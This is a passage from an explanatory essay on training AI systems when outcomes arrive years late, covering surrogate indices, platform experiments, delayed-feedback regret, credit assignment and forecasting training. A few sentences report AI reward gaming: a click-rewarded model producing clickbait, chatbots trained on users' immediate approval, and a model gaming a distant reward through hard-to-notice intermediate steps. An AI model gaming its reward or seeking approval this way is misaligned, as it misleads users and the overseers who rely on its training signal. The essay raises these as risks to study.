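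Athey and colleagues suggest that researchers build a library of indices that have matched late results in several studies. If six quarters of employment data proved enough for many job-training programmes, evaluators of the next one could rely on them. The library would need careful labels, because an index can miss much of a programme's effect. Hung and Chen (2026), in *The Proximal Surrogate Index*, used data from a randomized trial of Job Corps, an American training programme for disadvantaged young people. The programme raised weekly earnings in the fourth year by 15.30 dollars, but a standard index based on earnings and employment in the second and third years predicted a rise of only 7.05 dollars.

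Hung and Chen think a hidden common cause is to blame. Young people in Job Corps earn less at first because they are training instead of working, and their earnings rise later. But in the data used to fit the index, low early earnings are often a sign of low ability, which also lowers later earnings. The index therefore counts the earnings given up for training as a sign of low earnings later.

The proximal surrogate index corrects for the hidden trait, ability, by using two rough indicators of it. The first, whether the person had a high-school equivalency certificate, has to be related to ability but unaffected by the programme or by early earnings. The second, whether the person's first language was English, must have no bearing on later earnings once ability and early earnings are accounted for. The model uses the first indicator to adjust for ability. Because that indicator is noisy,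 the adjustment would be too small by itself, so the model uses the second to work out how much larger it should be. Adding both indicators to the standard index as background information hardly helped, giving an estimate of 7.30 dollars, while the proximal index gave 16.43 dollars.

That is much closer to the truth, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1 dollar to 32, so it includes the standard index's estimate. The assumption that a person's first language doesn't affect earnings is also debatable. The proximal index still assumes that the treatment has no direct effect on the late result. In the streaming example it would keep predicting a gain of 5 points, because data from before the late result can't show a harm that none of the early measures reflect.

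### Evidence from online platforms

Online platforms offer the best evidence on how often early measures mislead. The larger ones run over 10,000 experiments a year and let some go on long enough to compare the early and late results.

*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared early predictions with later results in 200 tests of recommendation algorithms at Netflix, covering 1,098 variants. It used a simple index that predicted a customer's average over 63 days from the same measure over the first 14. The index and the 63-day result led to the same statistical conclusion about 95 percent of the time, but always answering "no effect" would have been right 79 percent of the time, because that share of variants had no significant effect at 63 days. The figures for successful changes are more informative. Of the variants that the index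 picked as improvements, 79 percent were significant improvements at 63 days, and the index found 65 percent of all such improvements. None of the variants it picked turned out to be significantly harmful.

Missing a third of the improvements may be acceptable if a company can run more tests. The Netflix team calculates that it would need about 53 percent more two-week tests than two-month tests to find the same number of improvements, and the shorter cycle would allow up to four times as many tests. This assumes that extra tests take few resources and that there are enough good ideas to test. If so, a company can learn faster from a somewhat unreliable early measure than from a reliable late one. However, the late result in this case came after only two months and included the first two weeks.

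Yang, Eckles and colleagues (2020), in *Targeting for long-term outcomes*, studied a longer delay and came closer to training a model on the forecasts. The Boston Globe wanted to know which digital subscribers to offer a discount, from $6.93 to $4.99 a week for eight weeks, to earn the most over the long run. Yang and colleagues randomly chose 806 subscribers to receive the discount, giving those who seemed likely to cancel a higher chance. They predicted each subscriber's later revenue from six months of payments and reading habits, and used those predictions to train a model for choosing whom to target. After 18 months, they trained a second model on the actual revenue and compared the two.

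The model trained on forecasts earned $8 less per subscriber than the one trained on actual revenue, with a 95 percent confidence interval from $24 less to $5 more. The two models agreed on 72 percent of subscribers. A model trained to maximise revenue over the first one to six months did not do detectably better than offering no discounts. An index based on only one month of data also failed, which makes sense because the discount lasted eight weeks, so nobody had yet reacted to the price going back up.

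Yang and colleagues also show that an index can lead to good decisions even when its predictions are inaccurate. If the index predicts that a discount will gain 20 dollars from a certain kind of subscriber and it actually gains 2, the newspaper should offer it either way. An error costs money only when it changes the sign, so that the newspaper offers discounts that lose money or withholds ones that would make money. Early measures are therefore more useful for training than their accuracy might suggest, as long as the surrogate paradox is rare.

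On the platforms, effects seem seldom to change sign between the short and the long run. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities largely agreed on this. Microsoft, for example, could not find any experiment in which a significant result in one direction later became significant in the other. The experts also thought that an elaborate index often does little better than the simplest early measure, which is the same outcome measured early. The size of an effect changes more than its sign. A notification badge at Pinterest at first raised daily users by 7 percent and later by only 2.5 percent, while the effects of extra advertising on Pandora, a music service, more than doubled between two months and a year.

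In each of the exceptions, the change affected how good the product was, and people took a while to react. Facebook switched off some of its quality filters for a random group of users. The filters that mattered most were those against clickbait and pages stuffed with advertisements. After a month these users were more active by most measures, seeing about 0.4 percent more posts and other items, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. YouTube found the reverse when it demoted videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. People watched 0.5 percent less after three weeks, but by three months they were watching more than a comparison group. Sigerson and colleagues also mention games that raise revenue by squeezing more money out of their players, who then leave.

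These exceptions matter for training out of proportion to their number. A team of engineers tries a limited number of changes, most of which have nothing to do with clickbait, but a model rewarded for clicks will try whatever gets them, including clickbait. Chatbots trained on users' immediate approval run a similar risk. One participant described how people can do the same thing on purpose. Past experiments might show that activity on day 7 predicts activity on day 60, so a team sends everyone a notification every seven days. This raises activity on day 7 but makes it a poor predictor of activity on day 60.

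There is also some doubt about how rare reversals are. The experts thought published work exaggerates their frequency because they make interesting reading, but admitted nobody has collected the evidence systematically. Platforms also tend to stop an experiment early if the effect is very large in either direction, so the long experiments are not a fair sample.

### Updating as results come in

Spotify's system for recommending new podcasts revises its forecast every day, whereas an index gives one forecast at a fixed date. The late result is the number of days on which a listener plays a show in the 60 days after discovering it. Zhang and colleagues use the fact that this number becomes easier to predict as those days pass.

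The method uses past shows whose 60 days are over to estimate the typical pattern of listening and how strongly a show's early success tends to predict its later success. For a new show, the system starts with the typical pattern and a wide margin of uncertainty. As each day's listening comes in, it updates its estimate for all 60 days, including those still to come. Suppose past shows averaged 3 days of listening with a standard deviation of 1, and early and late success had a correlation of 0.8. If a new show's early figures are one standard deviation above average, and enough people have tried it for those figures to be reliable, the forecast rises from 3 days to 3.8 and its standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.6.

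The system uses that remaining uncertainty when it chooses what to recommend. For each listener, it randomly draws a plausible 60-day figure for every show from its current estimates and recommends the show with the highest draw. It therefore sometimes recommends a show whose forecast is slightly lower but more uncertain, and so keeps learning about that show, while rarely recommending one that is almost certainly mediocre.

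Zhang and colleagues define the value of progressive feedback as how much information partial results add about the final one, beyond what older, complete results provide. They prove an upper limit on the average loss from choosing worse shows. The limit shrinks in proportion to the remaining uncertainty, so in the example above it would fall by 40 percent. If early listening did not help predict later listening, the system would do no better than one that waited 60 days. In a test on real data, forecasts were fairly accurate after ten days. Live tests at Spotify showed large benefits, and the company now uses the method in recommendations for hundreds of millions of people.

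This approach is safer than a fixed index because the early figures don't have to be a perfect surrogate. If a show attracts people who soon lose interest, the figures from later days will bring the forecast down. But the approach requires plenty of past shows that resemble the new ones, and errors have to become visible within weeks. In a field where the final result takes ten years, a bad forecast could go uncorrected for most of a decade.

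### Fields without a stock of past experiments

Past experiments are the best protection against hidden common causes such as free time, and Bibaut and colleagues propose comparing many of them. Each experiment assigned people at random, so on average its two groups had the same amount of free time. If experiments that raised viewing by an hour also raised subscriptions, free time cannot explain the link. Comparing experiments therefore shows how changes in the early measure affect the late result, without mixing in differences between customers as a comparison of individual customers would.

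Chance differences between groups can distort this comparison. One group in an experiment will happen to have slightly keener customers, who both watch more and stay longer, so the early and late effects will appear to move together even if neither is real. The remedy is to split each experiment's customers into two halves at random and measure the early effect in one half and the late effect in the other, because chance differences in the two halves are independent. With enough experiments and some further assumptions, Bibaut and colleagues can also allow for effects that bypass some of the early measures.

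Few organisations have run enough long experiments to build an index of early measures from experiments alone. Sigerson and colleagues note that such an index needs at least as many long experiments as it has early measures, and that many platforms lack even that many. The experiments must also resemble the change being judged, since an index learned from changes to notifications may be badly wrong about changes to rankings. Running one more long experiment takes a platform months, but it takes about two decades for a kindergarten programme judged by adult earnings. For a civil-service reform, it is unclear what would count as a second experiment of the same kind.

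Without past experiments, people can still fit an index to ordinary records, as Athey and colleagues did with the other Californian counties. Two of the organisations at the workshop reported that such indices led to much the same decisions as late results. But in the 21-month Pandora experiment, a range of methods using ordinary records often gave biased estimates of the long-term effect, and sometimes got its sign wrong. People in a new field can find out whether such an index works there only by waiting for at least a few late results. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that there is "simply no substitute for a well-run long-term experiment", though they think even one or a few can be very useful for checking an index.

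Most of these successes involved results that build up gradually, such as employment, listening and subscription revenue, so the early part of the result was itself a good early measure. The workshop experts warned that the simple approach works poorly when the result is a rare, one-time event, such as booking a trip, or when the product is radically new. Drug approvals and start-up sales are rare, one-time events, and the drugs and companies are often new. These events have no early part to measure, so people in these slow professions have to choose some other early measure, and they need evidence from their own field that it predicts the result.

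If the early measure is badly chosen, the extra rounds of learning make things worse. When an early measure takes six months and the final result takes ten years, a company could adjust a model twenty times before the first final result comes in. If the early measure is subject to the surrogate paradox, all twenty adjustments could push the model in the wrong direction.

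## The case for training on late results directly

A model trained on final results would not depend on an early measure that might be misleading. Its trainers would have to wait longer and work out how much each of many decisions contributed to a single result, but some researchers think both problems are manageable.

The best-known advocates are David Silver, who led the work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning. In their 2025 paper *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, they argue that AI systems have nearly exhausted what they can learn from human text and should now learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions.

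### Rewards taken from the world

Language models have mostly worked in short episodes. A user asks something, the model answers, and little carries over to the next conversation. Silver and Sutton want agents to have a long stream of experience instead, as people do. A health agent connected to someone's wearable devices could follow their sleep, exercise and diet for months and adjust its advice. An education agent could teach someone a language over several years. A science agent could look for a new material by studying measurements, running simulations and proposing real experiments. In each case, a step may do no good at first, or even some harm, but still help in the long run.

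Silver and Sutton also want to change where the reward comes from. Developers often train models on what the two call human prejudgement, in which an expert rates a proposed action before anyone has tried it. They think this usually caps performance, because the agent can't discover a strategy that its raters underappreciate. An expert rating atorvastatin from the animal studies would have marked it down. Silver and Sutton prefer grounded rewards, which measure what happened afterwards. These can still come from people, for example when someone rates a cake after eating it instead of judging it from the recipe.

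Their main evidence comes from AlphaProof, a mathematics program that faced no delay because a proof checker immediately verified whether each step was valid. It started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs by people and then generated a hundred million more by trial and error. This training made it the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Silver has since started a laboratory, Ineffable Intelligence, to pursue learning from experience. Huang and Lin write in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that it will not use pre-training at all, though they work for Sequoia, one of its investors.

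An obvious risk is choosing the wrong reward. An agent that maximised a single signal, such as profit or resting heart rate, could do a lot of damage. Silver and Sutton suggest using a second neural network to combine signals according to the user's goal. For "improve my fitness", it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The user would occasionally report how satisfied they were, and the system would use those reports to correct the combination. A small amount of human feedback could then guide a large amount of learning.

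This should work for mistakes that the user notices in time. Someone whose agent makes them exercise to exhaustion will complain within a week. But if the agent lowers their resting heart rate without lowering their risk of a heart attack, they may have nothing to complain about for twenty years. Most of the signals in the essay, including heart rate and exam results, are really early measures, so in slow fields the proposal has the same weakness as a surrogate unless the late result eventually goes in as well. (Some researchers also object on safety grounds to optimising for the long run, but that is separate from whether it would work.)

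### What a delay costs

Theorists have worked out how much harm a delay does by itself. They measure it by regret, which is how much more a learner loses in total than it would have lost by following the best fixed policy from the start. In 2022 Jin, Lancewicki and colleagues, in *Near-Optimal Regret for Adversarial MDP with Delayed Bandit Feedback*, found methods whose regret grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{K + D}$$

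where *K* is the number of episodes and *D* is the total delay. They count the delay in episodes, not days. If each result arrives after the learner has started 100 more cases, then 10,000 cases have a total delay of a million. The table ignores constants and assumes that the most a learner can lose on one case is 1.

| Cases | Delay of each result, in cases | Regret | Average per case |
|---|---|---|---|
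| 10,000 | 0 | 100 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1,005 | 0.10 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 10,050 | 0.01 |
| 20 | 0 | 4.5 | 0.22 |
| 20 | 5 | 11 | 0.55 |

The delay makes regret ten times larger over 10,000 cases, but the learner still improves, and by a million cases its average loss is back to 0.01. The best earlier bound grew as (*K* + *D*) to the power of two-thirds. It guaranteed nothing for 10,000 cases each delayed by 100, because it comes to about 10,066, which is more than the learner could possibly lose.

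With 20 cases, removing the delay doesn't help much. Suppose an investor compares two ways of choosing companies, one that succeeds 60 percent of the time and one that succeeds 50 percent, by trying each on ten companies. The worse method will come out ahead about 25 percent of the time, and the two will tie another 16 percent. Even with all 20 results the next morning, the investor would have a good chance of drawing the wrong conclusion. The problem is worse in practice because the constants that the table leaves out grow with the number of situations and options.

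Under this formula, running more cases at once does little to make up for a long delay. Suppose an industry starts 100 drug programmes a year for 50 years and waits ten years for each result. It has 5,000 cases, each result arrives 1,000 cases late, and the average loss is about 0.45. If it starts 1,000 programmes a year instead, it has ten times as many cases, but each result arrives 10,000 cases late, and the average loss is still about 0.45. When the delay is long, the average loss depends almost entirely on the ratio of the waiting time to the whole period.

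That is a worst case, however, because Jin and colleagues allow the loss from each action to change between episodes in whatever way is hardest for the learner. If the world stayed the same, the delay would mainly do harm in the cases the learner handled before the first results came in. With 10,000 cases and a delay of 100, the total would then be nearer 200 than 1,005. A long delay therefore does most harm where conditions also change, as they do in venture investment.

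Jin and colleagues also assume that each late result comes labelled with the episode it belongs to. Kang and Kumar's doctor had no such labels and could not tell which treatment had caused an improvement. Drug approvals and fund returns have them, but people would have to argue about which episode the effects of a civil-service reform belong to.

### One verdict on many decisions

Late results usually come as a single outcome for a long series of decisions, but in theory this need not prevent effective learning. *Minimax Optimal Regret Bound for Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that a learner that sees only the total reward for each episode can still limit the growth of its regret to the square root of the number of episodes, at least when the situations and actions are few enough to list. IAIFI, an American institute for AI and physics,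 describes a proof by Jia, Rakhlin and Xie that, under standard statistical assumptions, learning from the final outcome is no harder than learning from feedback on every step.

Those assumptions matter because theorists have proved that, for some tasks, a learner with only the final result needs exponentially more attempts. If a combination lock with 20 two-way switches clicked whenever a switch was in the right position, anyone could open it in a minute. Without the clicks, they might have to try about a million combinations. Even in the favourable cases, the best guarantee in that work grows with the cube of the number of decisions, so ten times as many decisions might take a thousand times as many attempts. Nobody knows whether drug development is more like the favourable cases or the lock.

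A single pass or fail becomes less informative as tasks get longer, so researchers try in several ways to turn it into a separate signal for each step. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,547 papers on AI agents that carry out long tasks and found this pattern throughout.

**Discounting** distant rewards by the factor γ is the simplest method, on the theory that nearby actions are more likely to have caused a result. It works badly over long horizons. With γ at 0.99, a reward ten steps away keeps 90 percent of its value, but one 1,000 steps away keeps only about 0.004 percent. The choice of molecule at the start of a drug programme would get almost no credit for the approval. Raising γ to 0.9999 would preserve about 90 percent of the value over 1,000 steps, but nearly all of the thousand decisions would get the same credit, so the learner still couldn't tell which ones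 mattered.

**Temporal-difference learning** lets a learner update its opinion of a situation before the final result. Samuel's checkers program used an early form of it. The learner keeps an estimate *V* of how well things are likely to turn out from each situation *s*, and after each step it moves the old estimate towards the new one:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,[\,R + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,]$$

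Here *R* is any reward received on the way, *s′* is the next situation, and α sets how far the estimate moves. Suppose a company gives drugs entering phase II a 20 percent chance of approval, and one of them does well enough to reach a situation that the company rates at 50 percent. With α at 0.1, no reward yet and no discounting, the estimate for drugs entering phase II rises from 20 to 23 percent, years before the regulator decides.

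The 50 percent ultimately has to come from drugs that went through the whole process, though. If every estimate starts at zero, the first approval changes only the estimate for the last situation before it, the next approval changes the one before that, and so on. The learner can speed this up by going over the same records many times, which takes computing power instead of years. But if its estimate for a later situation is wrong, the error will spread to the estimates for earlier ones, as it would with a bad early measure.

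In **return redistribution**, a trainer uses complete records to fit a model that predicts the final result from everything that has happened so far, then rewards each step by how much it changed the prediction. Suppose the predicted chance of approval starts at 10 percent, rises to 25 when the company picks a certain molecule, falls to 20 when it picks a dose, and reaches 100 when the drug is approved. The molecule gets 15 points, the dose gets minus 5, and the later steps share the remaining 80. The points always add up to the final result minus the starting prediction, so the trainer moves the reward to earlier steps without changing the total. A step that accompanies success without causing it will also get points, because the model is fitted to predict the result, not to identify its causes.

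### Credit in hindsight

Hindsight credit assignment, which Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed in 2019, starts from the result and looks back. If an agent took some action more often in the attempts that succeeded than it did overall, the action probably helped. The credit for action *a* in situation *s* is a ratio,

$$\rho = \frac{h(a \mid s, \text{success})}{\pi(a \mid s)}$$

where π is how often the agent takes the action in that situation and *h* is how often it did so when it went on to succeed. A ratio above 1 means that the action deserves extra credit. The difficulty is estimating *h*, because a language model can choose among an enormous number of possible actions, and most of them never come up twice.

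Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *GraphHCA*, found a way to avoid estimating it. They assume that each action leads to exactly one next situation, and that the chance of success depends only on the current situation and not on how the agent got there. By Bayes' rule, the ratio is then equal to the chance of success after the step divided by the chance of success before it:

$$\rho = \frac{P(\text{success} \mid s')}{P(\text{success} \mid s)}$$

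Suppose an agent succeeds 10 percent of the time overall from a certain point, and 15 percent of the time if it first reads the instructions. The credit for reading them is 0.15 / 0.10, or 1.5. Counting attempts gives the same answer. Suppose the agent reads the instructions in 400 of 1,000 attempts and succeeds in 60 of those, and in 40 of the other 600. It read them in 40 percent of all attempts but in 60 percent of the successful ones, and 60 / 40 is 1.5.

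Zhu and colleagues use the logarithm of the ratio, so that the credits for successive steps add up. Going from a 10 percent chance to certain success gives a total credit of 2.30, of which reading the instructions gets 0.41. That step gets the same 0.41 in an attempt that later fails because of another mistake. The usual method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), assigns the same blame to every step in a failed attempt.

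One method estimates the chance of success from each situation by having a model attempt each task eight times, merging the points where different attempts reached an identical situation, and recording how often each situation led to success. It also discounts long routes slightly. In ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores, a small model succeeded 95.7 percent of the time with a discount factor of 0.95, but only 90.7 percent with a factor of 0.55, which discounts long routes more heavily. A strong discount can favour a short, unreliable route over a longer one that usually works.

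*Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the model itself to estimate how much credit each action deserves. The method, HCAPO, gives the model the ending of a successful attempt and measures how likely it would be to take each earlier action given that ending. Actions that are more likely in hindsight than the others in the same attempt get more credit. This adds only about 8 percent to the training time.

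*Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a project at Meta, trains agents that search for answers to hard research questions. The agent has to summarise its work as it goes and cite the steps that provided important evidence. The trainer then compares the citations across attempts at the same question. A search cited only in successful attempts gets extra credit, one cited only in failed attempts can get a larger penalty, and one cited in both gets no adjustment.

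| Method | Task | Success with equal credit for every step (GRPO) | Success with the new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| HCAPO | Household chores (ALFWorld) | 77.6% | 91.4% |
| HCAPO | Online shopping (WebShop) | 66.1% | 73.8% |
| GraphHCA | Household chores (ALFWorld) | 73.4% | 96.9% |
| GraphHCA | Online shopping (WebShop) | 75.4% | 82.4% |
| GraphHCA | Box-pushing puzzle (Sokoban) | 71.1% | 84.0% |
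| Self-Credit | Research questions (BrowseComp-Plus) | 33.3% | 47.0% |
| Self-Credit | Research questions (GAIA) | 34.3% | 39.2% |

The gains are large, although the comparisons are a bit rough. Both teams that used the shopping task trained the same 7-billion-parameter model, yet Zhu and colleagues scored 75.4 percent with ordinary GRPO, while Tan and colleagues scored 73.8 percent with their improvement on it. Part of Self-Credit's gain comes from the summaries, since a rival method that summarises but gives every step equal credit scored 36.9 percent on BrowseComp-Plus. Still, three teams using different methods all found that dividing credit more carefully helps a lot.

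All three need several attempts at the same task from the same starting point. That is easy in a simulated kitchen, but Warner-Lambert could not have developed atorvastatin eight times to see which decisions mattered. Comparing different drugs is a poor substitute, because two programmes hardly ever pass through an identical situation, which leaves nothing to compare. HCAPO comes closest to doing without repetition, since the model can reread a single success. But the credit then depends on the model's own judgement of what led to the success, which is what the training was supposed to teach it.

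GraphHCA's assumption that each action has one definite consequence also fails outside simulations. Suppose a mediocre drug does well in a phase II trial by luck, and its estimated chance of approval doubles. The ratio would give the decision to run the trial a credit of 2, although the same decision would usually have led to a disappointing result. A fair estimate would average over all the results the trial might have had, but the company saw only one.

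### Training on questions that history has already answered

One way to avoid the wait is to train on events whose results are already known. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, trained a language model to forecast real events such as elections, court decisions and company announcements. They took news articles published up to a certain date, generated yes-or-no questions about what would happen next, and had a separate model look up the answers in later news. The results came a few days to several weeks after the forecast date, but all were known by the time of training.

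The trainers used 5,120 questions. The model answered each one four times, each time reading the older articles, reasoning about them and giving a probability. The reward was the logarithm of the probability it had given to the actual outcome. A forecast of 80 percent earns −0.22 if the event happens and −1.61 if it doesn't. The average reward is highest when the forecast matches the true chance. If the true chance is 80 percent, a forecast of 80 percent will average −0.50, while a forecast of 95 percent will average −0.64.

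Turtel and colleagues then tested the model on 293 questions written by people at Metaculus, a forecasting website, all dated later than the training questions. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the result. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. Training lowered the model's score from 0.247, hardly better than always saying 50 percent, to 0.179. The trained model also beat a model from the same family with seven times as many parameters, which scored 0.211. The average gap between the model's stated confidence and how often it was right fell from 22 percentage points to 10.

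For forecasters, this largely removes the limit on rounds of learning. A trainer who changes a forecasting model can test it on the same past questions that afternoon. Turtel and colleagues adjusted their model 160 times, using 32 questions each time, without waiting for new outcomes.

The danger is leakage, where the answer is already in the model's training text. A language model trained on text about atorvastatin (Lipitor) will easily "predict" that the drug will succeed, and rewarding it for this would train its memory. Turtel and colleagues used only events settled after their model's training text ended. They also excluded articles without a clear date, and generated each question from information available at the time of the forecast. That last precaution matters because questions written afterwards tend to be about things that turned out to be important.

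These precautions are much harder to take when results are ten years late. For example, a drug programme might begin in 2016 and win approval in 2026. Training text that ended in 2025 wouldn't include the approval, but it may well include reports of the phase III trial. A model trained on that text would judge the decisions of 2016 with nine years of hindsight. A trainer could instead build a model entirely from text written before 2016, but it would have less to learn from and would probably be weaker. The only other option is to record a current model's judgements and wait for the results.

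### Storing predictions until the results arrive

In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) record forecasts and wait for the results, though only for a day. Each day their system collects upcoming events from 72 websites and turns them into about 2,000 questions, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will be 84 or 85 degrees. It keeps 500 that cover a range of subjects. At eight in the evening the model searches the web and makes four separate forecasts for each question. The system stores each forecast with the searches and reasoning behind it. At half past eight the next evening it looks up the results, fills in the rewards and uses the completed records to adjust the model. The answer can hardly leak, because in principle nobody knows it yet when the model makes its forecasts.

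Han and colleagues ran this for eight days with three small open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. Accuracy, Brier scores and calibration generally improved from day to day. On a harder set of questions, some of the trained models sometimes beat GPT-5.4 with web search, a much larger system. The models could consult betting and prediction markets, so some of the improvement may have come from learning to look up other people's predictions.

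Eight rounds of learning produced a visible improvement, which is encouraging for slow fields. But if each result took ten years, eight rounds would take 80 years, and each round used hundreds of questions. Even short delays caused trouble. On average, 36 percent of questions had no result at the scheduled time, because a website was late or an event had moved, and Han and colleagues discarded them. They name longer delays as a problem for future work.

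Another problem with a ten-year store of predictions is that the model that made them would be out of date. Standard training methods estimate how to improve a model from that model's own recent actions. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) argue in *Position* that AI systems should keep learning after release, and they describe how Cursor deals with this problem. It releases a new version of its suggestion model, collects programmers' reactions and retrains, all within about two hours, because reactions to an old version are of little use for adjusting a new one. Trainers can correct for the difference by giving more weight to actions that the new model is more likely to take. But over a long series of decisions, these weights multiply and can become very large. If the new model is 20 percent more likely than the old one to take each of 50 recorded actions, that record counts about 9,000 times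 as much as it otherwise would, and a single lucky success could dominate the training.

### Predicting an event and causing one

Both forecasting projects have an advantage that decision-makers lack. The weather in Dallas is the same whatever the model predicts, so a trainer can in effect replay the task by scoring four different forecasts against one result. An investor who gives a company money and advice sees how it does, but never finds out how it would have done without that help.

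A good forecaster may also give bad advice. Suppose companies run their largest trials for the drugs they have most faith in. A forecaster will then score better if it raises its estimate of a drug's chances when the trial is large. But enlarging the trial of a useless drug would cost the company more money without making the drug work. The forecaster has learned that large trials go with success, and its training didn't require it to learn whether they cause it.

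Forecasts can also affect events once people act on them. If a respected fund invests in a young company because a model predicts it will succeed, other investors may follow, and the company may succeed because of their money. Behdin and colleagues point out that systems that make decisions constantly affect events in this way. When the ride-hailing company Lyft assigns a driver to a passenger, it moves the driver to another part of the city, which changes which matches are possible next.

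Lyft trains its matching system on the consequences of its own decisions. Behdin and colleagues report that the system brought in over 30 million dollars of extra revenue a year, and that programmers using Cursor accepted 28 percent more of its suggestions after similar training. So learning directly from real consequences works, but Lyft makes hundreds of millions of matches a year and soon finds out how each one went.

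Silver and Sutton would bridge the gap with a world model, similar to the simulation in Patel's idea of dreaming. The agent would use the model to predict the consequences of its actions, and would correct the model when its predictions were wrong. To learn such a model for drug development, the agent would need records of what happened when companies made different choices in similar circumstances. Existing records are lopsided because companies develop the compounds they like and drop the rest, so nobody learns how the dropped ones would have done. Lyft dealt with a similar problem by running experiments that alternated between matching systems. A drug company could do something similar by choosing at random between two compounds it rated equally, but it could afford only a few such experiments in a decade and would wait another decade for the results.

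## The case that skill from quick tasks carries over to slow ones

If a model could learn good judgement on quick tasks and apply it to slow ones, developers would not have to wait for slow results to train it. A company could train its model on mathematics and programming, then let it run a drug programme without training it on whether drugs were approved. Venture firms, for example, already rely on something similar when they hire new investors for what they have done elsewhere, years before anyone knows how their first investments will turn out.

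### The laboratories' bet

In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel says the big research bet of the leading AI laboratories is that training on millions of checkable tasks, in thousands of different environments, will produce a general ability to solve problems. On this view, a model that had recovered from mistakes in enough different programs and spreadsheets could recover from mistakes anywhere and work towards a vague goal for weeks. In the most ambitious version, such a model could have built SpaceX if given 100 million dollars in 2002.

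OpenAI made a more modest claim when it launched Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports. According to the launch text, quoted in Interconnects' *What comes next with reinforcement learning*, OpenAI trained the agent on tasks involving a browser and Python, using the same methods as for o1. That model was already good at coding and mathematics, and Deep Research "builds on these reasoning capabilities to bridge that gap" to problems people face at work. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI has since announced an AI "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company wants a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028.

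Supporters of the bet can also point out that a language model has already been trained on company histories, trial reports, court judgments and memoirs, which describe the outcomes of a great many slow decisions. Quick tasks would then only have to teach it to reason well about that material. But the written record favors successes. Someone who reads about atorvastatin learns that Warner-Lambert's managers were right to press on despite discouraging animal studies. Less has been written about companies that did the same and failed.

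The other supporting argument is about the context window, which is the amount of text a model can take into account at once. People often say that new employees aren't worth their pay for the first six months. If six months of work fitted into the context window, a model could learn the job there, with no change to its parameters. Models' inefficient learning in training would then matter less, because developers train a model once and use it in billions of sessions.

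Fitting six months of work into a model's context would take a lot of memory. By Patel's figures, Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, stores 320 kilobytes for every token in its context. If six months of work came to 100 million tokens, that would be 32 terabytes. Developers are finding ways to reduce this. According to ZenML's *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Agent Tasks* (2026), the London company General Reasoning has its agents summarise their work whenever their context window fills up, and trains them to write summaries that help them finish the task. Patel doesn't think memory is the fundamental obstacle.

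A more basic problem for slow professions is that a context window can hold only feedback that has already arrived. In their first six months, new employees at a drug company learn how the company works and are corrected by colleagues, and a model could learn from the same experience. But none of the compounds they chose in that time will have reached approval, so neither the employees nor the model will know whether they chose well. Longer context windows therefore help much more with tasks that take a lot of work than with tasks where feedback comes late.

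### How OpenAI trained Deep Research

In 2025, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, noted that OpenAI described training on browser and tool-use tasks and said these abilities would help with harder problems. He inferred from this wording that reinforcement learning had made the model more reliable at the separate tasks within a long piece of research, such as finding a source or running a calculation. He attributed the model's ability to carry out the whole project to prompting and a longer running time. If so, OpenAI never had to trace a reward for the finished report back through millions of tokens.

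This lends some support to the case for transfer, because a model learned to do a long job without any training on the final result. Small improvements on each part could make that possible. Suppose a job has 20 parts and a mistake in any of them ruins it. An agent that gets each part right 95 percent of the time will succeed at 36 percent of jobs. If practice on the parts raises that rate to 99 percent, it will succeed at 82 percent of jobs.

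Lambert himself used the example to argue against training on sparse, distant rewards. The laboratories may have trained on the parts because they didn't know how to train on the whole. He was slightly pessimistic about tasks that take hours or days to give feedback, partly because they allow fewer repeated attempts. He also worried that a model with a distant reward has more opportunities to game it, since training can change many intermediate steps in ways that are hard to notice.

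The arithmetic also applies only to parts that someone can check. A drug programme includes choosing a disease and deciding when to give up on a compound, and nobody can score those decisions quickly. If the agent makes one such choice well only 30 percent of the time, it can't succeed more than 30 percent of the time overall, however good it is at the other 19 parts. The problem was easier for Deep Research, because a user can read a report and soon tell whether it is useful. Lambert thinks the final measure of its quality was close to human preference.

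His inference rests on a few sentences of marketing, and methods have changed since then. Meta's Self-Credit project, for example, trained research agents on whether their final answers were right. But those answers were quick to check, so it is still unclear whether practicing parts of a task is enough when the result of the whole task takes years.

### Patel's doubts

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told Patel that models tend to get worse as their context fills up, perhaps because developers train them on short contexts and people then use them with long ones. Patel takes this as a hint that training on short tasks doesn't necessarily produce competence at long ones. If it doesn't, he asks, how could practice at office work teach a model to build a business as well as Sam Walton, the founder of Walmart?

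He admits that he may be reading too much into the remark, and he probably is. Amodei was talking about the amount of text a model has to handle. A ten-year investment may involve less text than an afternoon of programming, so a model could perform badly on long contexts and still invest well.

Patel's better argument is that much of what people need to know for a job can be learned only by doing it: how the organisation fits together, how to work with its people and which mistakes keep happening. He compares today's models to a brilliant graduate student who keeps getting more classroom case studies but has never been allowed to take an internship. Practice on other tasks may help a model learn these things faster, but it would still have to learn them on the job.

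Even so, Patel gives transfer an important role in his picture of late 2027. Training on quick tasks makes an agent competent enough to start real work. It works alongside someone for a week, and that person then approves or rejects its work. If the work is approved, what the agent learned goes into its parameters, and it gradually gets better at neighbouring kinds of work. In a slow profession, however, approval after a week would be another early measure, because a colleague might like the agent's work on a drug that later fails.

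### Benchmarks and real work

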